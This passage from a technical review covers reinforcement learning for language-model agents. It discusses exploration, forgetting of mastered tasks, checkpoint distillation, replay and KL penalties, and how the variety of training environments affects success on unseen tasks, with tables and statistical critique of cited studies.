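| Sokoban | GRPO, adapted temperature | 39.1 | 72.5 |
| Frozen Lake | None | 26.3 | 89.1 |
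| Frozen Lake | PPO | 63.7 | 74.1 |
| Frozen Lake | PPO, adapted temperature | 65.0 | 80.0 |
| Frozen Lake | GRPO | 63.4 | 77.8 |
| Frozen Lake | GRPO, adapted temperature | 67.3 | 81.2 |

The adapted temperature improved both measures in all four comparisons, although pass@128 always stayed below that of the untrained model. Only the sampling changed, so the experiment is evidence that exploration causally affects success in these environments. But the method also reduced the number of tasks without any success, so it is unclear whether the agents benefited from a wider range of approaches or simply from more groups with a learning signal.

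Other remedies select tasks that still provide a signal. Wang, Wang and colleagues kept only the tasks whose rewards varied most within a group. With proximal policy optimisation in Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the tasks delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it during the run. They also report that removing the KL penalty and loosening the clipping of upward changes both raised success and prolonged stable training.

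Raising the upper clipping limit helps rare actions most. With the usual limit of 1.2 times the starting probability, an action that starts at 0.01 has no incentive to grow beyond 0.012, while one that starts at 0.8 can grow to 0.96. These results come mainly from very small models, and preventing collapse in the training environment does not necessarily improve transfer to another one.

Rewarding variety directly has less support. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a limited entropy term to the advantage, because words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", tend to occur where entropy is high. The paper addresses reasoning problems, so its relevance to agents is indirect. Zhai and colleagues gave their search agent a bonus of 0.1 when a rollout retrieved a set of pages that no other rollout in the batch had. This agent solved 78 of the 100 two-step questions at least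 once, compared with 81 without the bonus. A technical fault ended its training after 700 of the planned 1,000 steps, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Zhang and colleagues extract more information from failed rollouts without changing how the agent explores. Before training, a language model writes a checklist for each type of task. During training, the agent earns small rewards for finding relevant information or completing a required step, and loses some for invalid commands. It gets an extra reward only the first time it meets a condition in a rollout, so it gains less from repeating a useful action. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method beat competing methods in WebShop by 6.0% to 12.6%. The comparison shows that failed rollouts contain usable information, but it does not show that the agent explored more widely.

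Training on easy tasks first also affects the learning signal from hard ones. In TextCraft, Xi and colleagues' untrained 3-billion-parameter model succeeded on 2.3% of attempts at hard test tasks. At that rate, at least 83% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success and so give no signal. After training on easy tasks, the model succeeded on 49.4% of attempts, so hard tasks would give a signal far more often.

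The fairest test of ordering compares easy-to-hard training with hard-to-easy training, because both use the same tasks. Easy-to-hard training scored higher overall on the test tasks in nine of ten combinations of model and environment, by 1.9 points on average across all ten. It beat training on a random mixture in seven of ten, by only 0.6 points on average. The effect of ordering is therefore small. A lack of signal at the start also does not always prevent learning, since the 3-billion-parameter model reached 42.2% on hard TextCraft tasks after training on hard tasks alone.

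An agent trained only with the full number of turns has not practised finishing in a quarter of them. Zhu and colleagues therefore drew a different turn limit for each group of rollouts, from 10% to 100% of the maximum, and stated it in the instructions. A tighter limit makes early decisions matter more and leaves less room to recover from mistakes. With a quarter of the turns, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@8 was 37.6% in Frozen Lake, compared with 28.7% under ordinary GRPO, and 38.1% in programming, compared with 29.2%. It was also slightly higher than under ordinary GRPO with all the turns.

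Wang, Wang and colleagues also trained agents in another environment, Sokoban. They fixed the number of rollouts per update and varied how they divided these between tasks. More attempts per task give the agent more chances to find a rare solution, but each update then covers fewer tasks.

| Rollouts per task | Sokoban | Sokoban with new symbols | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
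| 16 | 20.3 | 21.5 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 20.3 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 25.4 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 19.9 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 19.5 | 22.3 | 12.5 |

Success in Sokoban itself hardly changed, while success in Frozen Lake was highest with four rollouts per task and 9 points lower with one or two. Each figure comes from 256 test tasks, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the difference between four rollouts and 16 or 32 could be noise. The drop with one or two rollouts is more likely to be real. With so few attempts at each task, the agent can hardly compare different approaches to the same problem.

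## How forgetting during training lowers success

An agent can also lose an approach after learning it. Every update changes parameters that the model uses for all its tasks, so learning one task can make it worse at another. Forgetting tasks from earlier in the run lowers the agent's final training success. The agent can also forget abilities it had before the run, which lowers its success on unseen tasks, sometimes below that of the model it started from.

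### Questions that earlier checkpoints answered

Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout a training run and usually keep only the one with the best validation score. To find out what the discarded checkpoints could do, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-OPD*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 steps to answer HotpotQA questions using a search tool. They saved a checkpoint every five steps and tested all 100 on the same validation questions. The last checkpoint answered 2,808 questions correctly, while 4,553 questions, or 62% more, were each answered correctly by at least three checkpoints. The last checkpoint therefore failed on at least 1,745 of those 4,553 questions.

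The simplest version of this measure is the union, which contains every question that at least one checkpoint answered correctly. A single lucky success is enough to put a question in the union, so Bian and colleagues also count the questions that at least two or three checkpoints answered correctly.

Requiring three successes out of 100 still lets in a lot of luck. Suppose the model has a steady 10% chance of answering a certain question, so that it neither learns nor forgets anything about it. The chance that fewer than three of 100 independent checkpoints answer it is

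0.9¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹⁹ + 4,950 × 0.1² × 0.9⁹⁸ ≈ 0.002

The question would almost certainly count as solved, although the last checkpoint would get it wrong nine times out of ten. Even a question with a steady 3% chance would count as solved 58% of the time. If a model always answered 50 of 100 questions correctly and had a 10% chance on each of the others, every checkpoint would answer about 55 correctly, and nearly all 100 questions would reach three successes. The number counted as solved would then exceed a single checkpoint's score by about 82%, a larger difference than in the experiment, without any forgetting.

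Real checkpoints fluctuate less freely than this. Bian and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next token, so a checkpoint's answer does not vary randomly between attempts. Checkpoints five steps apart are also similar, so 100 of them provide fewer independent chances than the calculation assumes. But when two answers are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the parameters can reverse their order, and the scoring can count a correct answer as wrong if it is not a short phrase. The paper does not estimate how large a difference such reversals alone would produce. A long run of correct answers to a question followed by a long run of wrong ones would be better evidence of forgetting than a total of three successes.

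### Using old checkpoints as teachers

Bian and colleagues then tried to recover the lost answers through on-policy distillation, in which a student model attempts a task. At each point in these attempts, a teacher model calculates the probability it would give each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student started as the best checkpoint of a finished run, and the teachers were that run's other checkpoints.

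Most old checkpoints are worse than the student overall, so the method uses them selectively. It counts the validation questions that each old checkpoint answers correctly and the student does not, giving more weight to questions that recent teachers have not covered. The checkpoint with the highest total becomes the teacher for the next few updates. The student and the teacher then make several attempts at each training task. The student learns only from tasks where the teacher succeeds more often, and only from its own failed attempts at them.

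The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on seven sets of questions. The training questions came from the same sources as two of these sets, and the other five are unseen.

| Model | After GRPO | After distillation | Gain, two training sources | Gain, five unseen sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.6 | 38.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.8 | 46.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
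| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.8 | 50.4 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

Both Qwen2.5 models improved about as much on unseen sources as on those used in training. The 3-billion-parameter model's success rate also rose in the other environments, for example from 63.0% to 66.0% in WebShop and from 88.5% to 91.0% in ALFWorld.

The gains show that old checkpoints contain something useful, but part of the improvement may come from more training. After GRPO, distillation raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 42.1% to 45.4% on one training source and from 34.8% to 37.9% on the other. A rival method, which alternates between averaging old checkpoints and further reinforcement learning, reached 45.0% and 37.4%. Distillation without the filters on tasks and attempts added only about half a point, so the choice of what to learn does matter. A run that continued ordinary GRPO with the same number of extra rollouts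 would show how much the old checkpoints contribute.

Distillation also causes forgetting. On 2,000 validation questions, the Qwen3 student gained 60 correct answers and lost 45. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 17% of the time. For each of the 60 questions gained, at least one of the 100 old checkpoints had answered correctly, but with so many checkpoints, this is weak evidence that the student had recovered a lost skill.

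### Re-testing tasks that the agent had mastered

The coding experiments in *Arctic-SWE* measure forgetting more directly. Once the training procedure retires a task as mastered, the agent never practises it again. Liu, Wang and colleagues later tested whether the agent could still solve the retired tasks.

A task retires after one group of eight rollouts that all succeed, so some tasks might retire by luck. An agent with an 80% success rate on a task has a 17% chance of this (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). To distinguish luck from forgetting, the team sampled 300 tasks from each of three collections, all retired by step 350, and scored the checkpoints from steps 350 and 500 on them, with four rollouts per task. If luck were the main reason for later failures on retired tasks, the agent's score would already be clearly below 1 at step 350, whereas if the agent forgets, its score should start near 1 and fall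 by step 500.

| Collection | 4B model, step 350 | 4B model, step 500 | 9B model, step 350 | 9B model, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 0.952 | 0.851 | 0.973 | 0.968 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 0.946 | 0.845 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
| Scale-SWE | 0.968 | 0.852 | 0.970 | 0.967 |

The smaller model's score fell by 0.10 to 0.12 on tasks it really had mastered, while the score of the larger, 9-billion-parameter model, trained with the same settings, barely fell. Each model was tested on the tasks it had retired, but the difference in tasks does not explain the contrast, because the larger model also scored 0.960 at step 500 on the R2E-Gym tasks that the smaller model had retired.

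Part of the loss concerns the format of the output. On R2E-Gym, malformed or truncated output ended 28 of the smaller model's 1,200 rollouts early, up from 3. Each such rollout scores −1. Even if all 25 additional ones would otherwise have succeeded, they account for only 0.04 of the 0.10 fall, so most of the fall must have other causes.

The training reward concealed the loss. To keep the average comparable as tasks retire, Liu, Wang and colleagues count every retired task as solved:

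adjusted reward = (m + (D − m) × r) ÷ D

Here D is the number of tasks, m is the number retired and r is the average reward on the rest. At step 450, 48% of the smaller model's tasks had been retired and the rest averaged 0.258, so the adjusted reward was 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.258, or about 0.61. This assumes that the retired tasks would still average 1. If they averaged 0.85, as the sample did at step 500, the adjusted reward would be about 0.54.

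From step 250 to step 450, the adjusted reward fell by only 3.4%, while success on the held-out SWE-bench Verified problems fell from 64.2% to 55.6%. A generalisation gap calculated from the adjusted reward would have grown, partly because forgotten tasks still counted as training successes. The timing suggests that forgetting contributed to the fall in held-out success, but other changes in the same period could also have contributed. A second run that continued training on the retired tasks would test this.

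### A stress test on 160 tasks

Supervised fine-tuning can fit a small set of examples almost perfectly, so developers use this as a basic check of their software. Liu, Wang and colleagues wanted the same check for reinforcement learning. They chose 160 coding tasks that Qwen3.5-4B had solved at least once in four attempts and trained on them repeatedly. The aim is to memorise these tasks, which tests whether a model can retain what it learns under a given training procedure. The test doesn't measure performance on unseen tasks.

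| Training procedure | Success on the 160 tasks |
|---|---|
| Adapted public recipe (Prime-RL) | about 70%, then collapse by epoch 11 |
| No reward for invalid or unsubmitted work | 74.5%, then collapse from epoch 42 |
| Also no reward for raw output with format errors | about 80%, with a peak of 87.3% |
| Also corrected rollout and training software | 93.0% in epochs 100–150, 95.8% in epochs 200–230 |

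An epoch here is about one pass through the 160 tasks. The format errors matter because the software that reads the agent's commands often repairs malformed ones and runs them. If the rollout then succeeds, training reinforces the malformed command along with the rest of the rollout.

The software corrections address a different problem. The agent produces new rollouts while the trainer is still updating the model, which saves time but means that a rollout can come from a version several updates old. Rounding also made the rollout program and the trainer assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The team aligned the calculations, discarded stored intermediate results after each update and spread the work so that fewer rollouts went out of date. Even with these corrections, the Prime-RL recipe collapsed, and so did the procedure that only withheld reward for invalid work.

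Faulty training therefore causes some apparent forgetting. The team also tested a public recipe called SkyRL, which waits for all rollouts to finish before each update. At update 29, the agent's success rate fell to 36.2% as the share of rollouts in which it submitted its work dropped from 96% to 61%. Success recovered within two updates. The agent could hardly have relearned how to fix bugs that quickly, so it had probably lost the habit of submitting its work. The recipe's small KL penalty did not prevent the drop.

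### Rates of gain and loss

Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the balance between learning and forgetting with a simple model. Let q be the share of solvable tasks that the agent has mastered. At each update, it gains a share g of the tasks it has not mastered and loses a share d of those it has:

change in q = g(1 − q) − dq

Mastery stops rising at q = g ÷ (g + d), where gains equal losses. This is d ÷ (g + d) short of full mastery.

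Suppose the rate of gain, g, is 0.10 per update and the loss rate, d, is 0.01. Mastery then levels off at 0.10 ÷ 0.11, or about 91%. At that point, the agent gains a tenth of the missing 9% at each update and loses a hundredth of the 91%. Both amounts are about 0.9 points, so training for longer does not help. Halving d or doubling g would raise the ceiling to about 95%.

Forgetting has little effect early in training. With these rates, an agent that starts with no tasks mastered has mastered about 63% of them after ten updates, compared with 65% if it never forgot anything. After 50 updates, the figures are 91% and 99%. A developer who compares two training procedures over a few epochs could easily miss the difference.

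The team also applies the model to full training sets. If solvable tasks make up a share ρ of the set, the average reward stays at least ρ × d ÷ (g + d) below the best attainable value. With the rates above and ρ = 0.5, that gap is about 4.5 points. The team concludes that neither more data nor a larger language model would remove this limit, but this holds only if the two rates stay roughly the same. Their re-test suggests that the rates do change, since the 9-billion-parameter model kept its retired tasks much better than the smaller one. The loss rate probably also depends on how often the model practises a task.

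### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

Success on unseen tasks depends on how much of the original model's ability survives training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how well reinforcement learning and SFT preserve that ability. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings, which let them compare the two methods at equal success on the new task. Scores on the unrelated benchmarks barely changed after reinforcement learning but fell after SFT, most steeply for the models trained on mathematics.

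To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues designed an experiment small enough to repeat many times. They first trained a network to classify pictures of digits and clothes, then trained it only on a new digit task, in which any even number was a correct answer for a picture of an even digit and any odd number for a picture of an odd digit. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothes.

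The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, measured on the new task alone:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) × log(π₀(y) ÷ π(y))

The sum runs over the possible answers y. A curve fitted to this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods and settings. Measures of how far the network's parameters had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%, which is still a strong relation but leaves room for other causes.

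Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because it is on-policy, meaning that it trains on the model's own attempts. For example, a task might have two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. The original model gives A with probability 0.6, B with 0.2 and C with 0.2. If training only removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B, the new model gives A with probability 0.75 and B with 0.25, and its divergence from the original is log(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.22. If every demonstration uses B, SFT pushes the model towards B alone, and the divergence approaches log(1 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 1.61. This is about seven times as large, although both models always answer correctly.

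Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the model closest to the original among those that always succeed. Their proof uses the divergence of the new model from the old one, as in the example, but their best predictor of forgetting is the divergence of the old model from the new one. This difference is probably minor, because the divergence in the proof predicted forgetting almost as well in the small experiment, explaining 93% of the variation. The proof also assumes that the set of possible models is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two of its models, but real networks do not guarantee this.

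Two further tests suggest that forgetting depends more on the distance from the starting model than on the training method. In the digit task, the researchers calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. A network trained on those labels with SFT forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. In the other test, SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues similarly found that SFT could match GRPO when it trained a model to imitate a GRPO-trained one.

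Another possible explanation for why reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT is that it also learns from wrong answers, which SFT does not use. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) favour this explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two explanations separately on the chemistry questions. A method that trains only on the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while a method that uses wrong answers from another model forgot about as much as SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also links reduced forgetting to on-policy data.

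These experiments do not show whether the relation holds for the largest models or for long agent tasks. They also do not cover training on slightly outdated rollouts, as *Arctic-SWE* did with its coding agents.

### Training in one environment after another

Developers often want to train an agent that already works well in one environment to work in another. Xi and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one environment until it stopped improving and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of their five environments. The table shows the scores in the first environment.

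| First environment | Before the second | After WebShop | After SearchQA | After TextCraft | After ALFWorld | After BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 86.5 | – | 85.1 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| SearchQA | 46.1 | 46.2 | – | 46.2 | 42.9 | 45.4 |
| TextCraft | 80.9 | 77.0 | 71.6 | – | 76.5 | 74.9 |
| ALFWorld | 92.0 | 87.8 | 90.6 | 91.2 | – | 85.6 |
| BabyAI | 88.8 | 90.7 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 89.3 | – |

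The agents mostly kept the earlier skill. Their scores on it fell in 15 of the 20 cases, but the average loss over all 20 was only 2.0 points, against an average gain of about 41 points from the first round of training. The largest loss was 9.25 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA, which is a fifth of what the model had gained in TextCraft. The agents also learned the second environment about as well as agents trained only in that one.

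In environments used in neither round of training, the second round changed the agent's scores by only +0.3 points on average, but individual changes ranged from −23.3 to +23.5. An agent trained in ALFWorld scored 72.9 in BabyAI, but after further training in WebShop it scored 49.7, below the untrained model's 67.0. After the second round, the agent scored below the untrained model in 20 of the 60 results for such environments. Training in an environment thus seems to stabilise the agent's skill there, while skills it never practised can improve or decline with later training.

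Xi and colleagues also trained agents in all five environments in turn. Their final scores were comparable to those of an agent trained on a random mixture, although forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA could be greater over these longer sequences.

### What an SFT warm-up protects

Liu and colleagues observed a similar effect of earlier practice, this time from SFT. They applied the same reinforcement learning to two checkpoints. Only V2 had an SFT warm-up beforehand, which covered SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives the change in success, in percentage points, in environments not used in the reinforcement learning. It omits WebShop after ALFWorld training because the paper gives conflicting figures for it.

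| Trained in | Tested in | Covered by the warm-up? | Change from V1 | Change from V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | yes | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | yes | −5.3 | −1.9 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | yes | −15.0 | −4.9 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | no | +1.5 | −4.3 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | no | +0.3 | −5.1 |

In the environments the warm-up covered, success fell by an average of 13.2 points without the warm-up and 3.7 with it. The model itself generated the warm-up's ALFWorld and WebShop rollouts, and they were not selected for success, so they cannot have taught it much about how to succeed. They may have limited the forgetting by tying the model's existing behaviour more firmly to those environments.

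The warm-up had the opposite effect in Sokoban, which it did not cover. Liu and colleagues conclude that a warm-up makes uncovered abilities more vulnerable, and they recommend mixing in as many environments as possible. The evidence for this half of the conclusion is weaker because it comes from one environment where the success rate was low to begin with. The starting rates all match whole numbers of successes out of 128, which suggests a test of 128 attempts. A test of that size has a standard error of about 3 points at V2's 14.1%, so falls of 4 to 5 points could be partly noise.

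### Forgetting less than SFT is not forgetting little

These results seem to conflict. In *RL's Razor*, reinforcement learning barely changed other abilities. But Liu and colleagues found that success fell in nearly every environment outside training, and Hu and colleagues found an average fall of about 3 points in subjects outside training.

One reason is that Shenfeld and colleagues compare two methods at equal success on the new task, so reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than the other method and still cause a lot. It tends towards the closest model that succeeds, but that model may be far from the starting one. By the calculation in the example with answers A, B and C, a model that starts at 80% success has to move by at least log(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.22 to succeed every time, and one that starts at 2% by at least log(1 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 3.9. Learning an unfamiliar agent environment may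 therefore cause more forgetting than improving at familiar question types. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody has yet tested it by measuring the divergence in agent environments with different starting success rates.

The amount of forgetting measured also depends on which abilities are tested. The six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* cover abilities such as general knowledge and following instructions, which a model has practised extensively before any agent training. The model is much weaker at ALFWorld at that stage, so a small change in its behaviour may be enough to disrupt that skill.

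The amount of earlier practice could also explain why Xi and colleagues found so little loss in environments where they had already trained the agent. They switched environments only after training had levelled off, whereas V1 had only 20 steps of practice in WebShop before it lost 19.4 points there. The two experiments use different models and environments, so the comparison is only suggestive. Varying the length of training before the switch would test this explanation.

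### Replay and KL penalties

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old material into the new training. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* while training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, with reinforcement learning. Training on mathematics alone lowered performance on a perception task by 7%. Adding general data, including perception tasks, raised it to 2% above the original model's.

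Their method also adjusts the weight of each training objective as it goes. An objective gets a higher priority score s if its loss has recently fallen or fluctuates a lot. With K objectives, its weight is

weight = K × e^(s/T) ÷ (sum of e^(s/T) over all objectives)

The default T of 5 keeps these weights close together. With two objectives whose scores are 1.8 and 1.0, the weights are about 1.08 and 0.92. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the replayed data rather than the weighting.

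A KL penalty is the other common remedy. Phan and colleagues point out that it usually applies only to prompts from the current task, so it does not guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. An agent could keep its wording in the web shop close to the original model's and still change how it would act in a simulated house. This is compatible with *RL's Razor*, where divergence on the new task predicts forgetting well on average, but not perfectly.

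The alternative is to apply the penalty to old material. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, did this during supervised fine-tuning, and they had the model write the old material itself. Before training on something new, they freeze a copy of the model and sample text from it. The training objective then becomes

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × KL divergence from the frozen copy on its own text

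where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learned four simple tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and reversing digits. With ordinary training, it completely lost each earlier task. With examples from its own frozen copy, it kept them all.

In a more realistic test, Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They prompted the model with only the marker that opens a text, and it generated passages resembling its original training data. A KL penalty on these passages almost eliminated forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. A KL penalty on text from another developer's training data worked equally well, but simply training the model to imitate that text made forgetting worse, perhaps because the model had to learn another new distribution.

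Even with replay, a model needs spare capacity to learn new material without forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained models of 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but one that had seen 17,000 had little capacity left and could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the difference between their two coding models, but have not tested capacity separately from the models' other differences.

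None of these replay experiments used agents in multi-turn environments, so it is uncertain how much replay would help there. Building on the coding experiment, a developer could regularly test an agent on retired tasks and resume training on those it no longer solves. The 4-billion-parameter model would suit this trial because it lost a tenth of its score on retired tasks within 150 steps. A control run with an equal number of other tasks in place of the replayed ones would show whether the replay itself prevents the loss.

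## Which environments and training settings narrow the gap

Replay protects only the skills that a developer thinks to include. In an environment that developers did not anticipate, an agent depends on what carries over from its training environments. Developers can influence what carries over through the number and kind of training environments, and through settings such as whether the agent reasons before it acts.

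### Adding environments, tasks or rollouts

A developer can expand training data by building new environments, writing more tasks for existing ones, or running more rollouts of each task. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied these three quantities one at a time. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B solves mathematics problems by running Python code, and each environment is a different version of the Python server. One version keeps variables between commands, another clears them, and a third cuts off output after 200 characters. Each mathematics problem is a task. The test consists of competition problems, such as those from the AIME exam.

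He and colleagues kept the amount of training nearly constant. Whether an agent trained in 8 environments or 256, it worked on the same 10,240 tasks and produced about 2 million rollouts over 1,000 updates. An agent with 256 environments therefore practised 1/32 as much in each one as an agent with 8. The amount of training also stayed nearly constant across the runs with 320 to 10,240 tasks. Only the runs with 1 to 32 rollouts per task-environment pair used more computation as the number of rollouts grew.

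The runs cannot have been matched quite as exactly as the paper describes. Each run reportedly used 256,000 different pairs of task and environment, but the run with the fewest environments had only 81,920 possible pairs (8 environments × 10,240 tasks), so the agent must have met each pair about three times. Part of the benefit of more environments may therefore come from less repetition. The run with the fewest tasks also had only 81,920 possible pairs (320 tasks × 256 environments), so repetition probably doesn't explain why adding environments and adding tasks have different effects.

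He and colleagues convert held-out success into a loss, L = −log(success), which is 0 for an agent that always succeeds. They then fit

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

Here D is the number of environments, tasks or rollouts, K is a constant, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. The exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as D grows.

For environments, α is 0.41, so doubling their number multiplies the removable part of the loss by 2^(−0.41), or about 0.75. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of the held-out tasks. Its loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693. The fitted L∞ is 0.10, so the removable part is 0.593, and doubling the environments reduces it to 0.446. The new loss is 0.546, which corresponds to a success rate of 57.9%. The table repeats the calculation for tasks and rollouts.

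| What doubles | α | Fall in removable loss | Success, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 57.9% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 55.1% |
| Rollouts per pair | 0.11 | 7% | 52.2% |

These success rates are upper limits, because each is calculated as if all of the removable loss came from having too little of the quantity doubled in that row.

The order of the three exponents was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of task that He and colleagues tried. They claim only this order, not the exact values, but some of their success rates don't fit the exponents. To choose their settings before fitting any curves, they ran the same model on the same kind of problem with different amounts of data. If α were 0.41, each doubling of the data would lower the loss by three quarters as much as the previous doubling, whatever the values of K and L∞. The last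 column applies this rule to the measured gain from 64 to 128 environments.

| Environments | Measured success | Success expected from α = 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.1% | – |
| 128 | 30.4% | – |
| 256 | 31.2% | 32.3% |
| 512 | 31.5% | 33.7% |

The measured gains shrink much faster than the formula predicts. In the same preliminary runs, using eight times as many environments added 3.4 points, and using eight times as many tasks added 3.3. Increasing rollouts from 2 to 16 added 5.6 points but used more computation. The exponents may fit smaller collections better, but these runs do not show that environments matter most.

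### New worlds and new versions of old ones

A comparison that doesn't rely on a fitted curve gives clearer evidence that variety helps. He and colleagues fixed the number of environments at 64 and the amount of computation, and changed only how many code repositories or apps the environments came from. For the coding agents, the environments ranged from 64 versions of a single repository, with different test programs or editing commands, to eight versions each of eight repositories. They tested the coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, whose 12 repositories do not appear in the training data, and the app agents on tasks that need at least one unseen app.

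| Training environments | Success in unseen repositories | Success with unseen apps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 source, 64 versions | 18.0% | 28.1% |
| 2 sources, 32 versions each | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| 4 sources, 16 versions each | 25.2% | 35.6% |
| 8 sources, 8 versions each | 26.1% | 36.5% |

Going from one repository to eight raised success by 8.1 points, more than half of which came from adding the second repository. The last step added only 0.9 points, but it also halved the number of versions of each repository, which may have cancelled part of the benefit.

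From these runs, He and colleagues estimate an exponent of 0.44 for new worlds, such as repositories and apps, and 0.28 for new versions of the same world, which is about the same as their exponent for tasks. Changing only the random seed gives 0.07, so an agent seems to learn little from many near-copies. The researchers also found that extra tasks barely help when there are few environments.

A generated environment cost $4.10 and a generated task $0.18, so a developer could buy about 23 tasks for the price of one new version of a familiar world. He et al. estimate that even new worlds stop being the best purchase at about $40 each, and a repository with working tests may well cost more than that.

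They used their formula to divide a larger budget and trained Qwen3-14B with that split. It reached 51.3%, compared with 42.9% for a plan that allocated nearly all of the budget to rollouts. But their rollout-heavy plan also keeps the model small, so part of the difference may come from model size.

### Fifty unseen kinds of reasoning problem

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 environments by hand and also found that variety helps. Each environment generates unlimited problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. The model answers in a single turn without tools, so the experiment tests reasoning, not multi-turn agents. Papers use the word "environment" so differently that He and colleagues classify RLVE as a way of adding tasks.

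Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments and drew 50 test problems from each. They trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the other environments, with the same settings each time. Training on more environments made all four models more accurate on the unseen ones. A single environment could supply unlimited problems, so a shortage of problems cannot explain the improvement. In Procgen, by contrast, training on more levels of the same game helped.

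Each larger collection contained the smaller ones, so a few especially useful environments among the last 240 added could account for much of the final gain. Training on several random collections of each size would separate the effect of the number of environments from the effect of particular ones.

Zeng and colleagues also adapt the difficulty to the model. Every environment starts with its easiest problems. Once the model solves 90% of the problems at the hardest current level, the environment adds a harder level and eventually drops the easiest. The model therefore keeps getting problems it can still learn from. After 400 training steps, the hardest level ranged from 0 to 12 across environments, so a single fixed setting would have suited few of them. Training with adapted difficulty beat training on a fixed range of levels from 0 to 20.

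Training on the full set of 400 environments also helped ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that had stopped improving on its original data. Its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Further training on the original data raised the score by only 0.49 points, with more than three times the computation. The two training sets differ in their problems, variety and difficulty, so this comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of the number of environments alone.

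### Rich observations and long plans

The choice of environments may matter even when a developer uses only a few. Liu and colleagues looked for properties that distinguish environments where training preserves an agent's success in other environments, and settled on two. The first is how much information the agent has to read at each step, measured in characters per observation. The second is how much planning a task takes, measured by the average number of steps per attempt, with a failed attempt counted as 50 steps, the maximum.

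The table covers agents that started from V2, the checkpoint with the SFT warm-up. For each test environment, Liu and colleagues ranked the agents trained in other environments from best to worst. They then added up each agent's three ranks, so the best possible total is 3. The last column gives the average change in success from V2, in percentage points.

| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Sum of ranks | Average change elsewhere |
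|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 | −6.7 |

All four agents became less successful outside their training environment, so a better rank only means a smaller loss. The two best training environments have long observations and long attempts, while WebShop has short attempts and ALFWorld has short observations. Realism does not seem to help. Agents trained in the abstract Sokoban succeeded in SciWorld 13.0% of the time, compared with 10.0% for agents trained in ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld's actions resemble SciWorld's.

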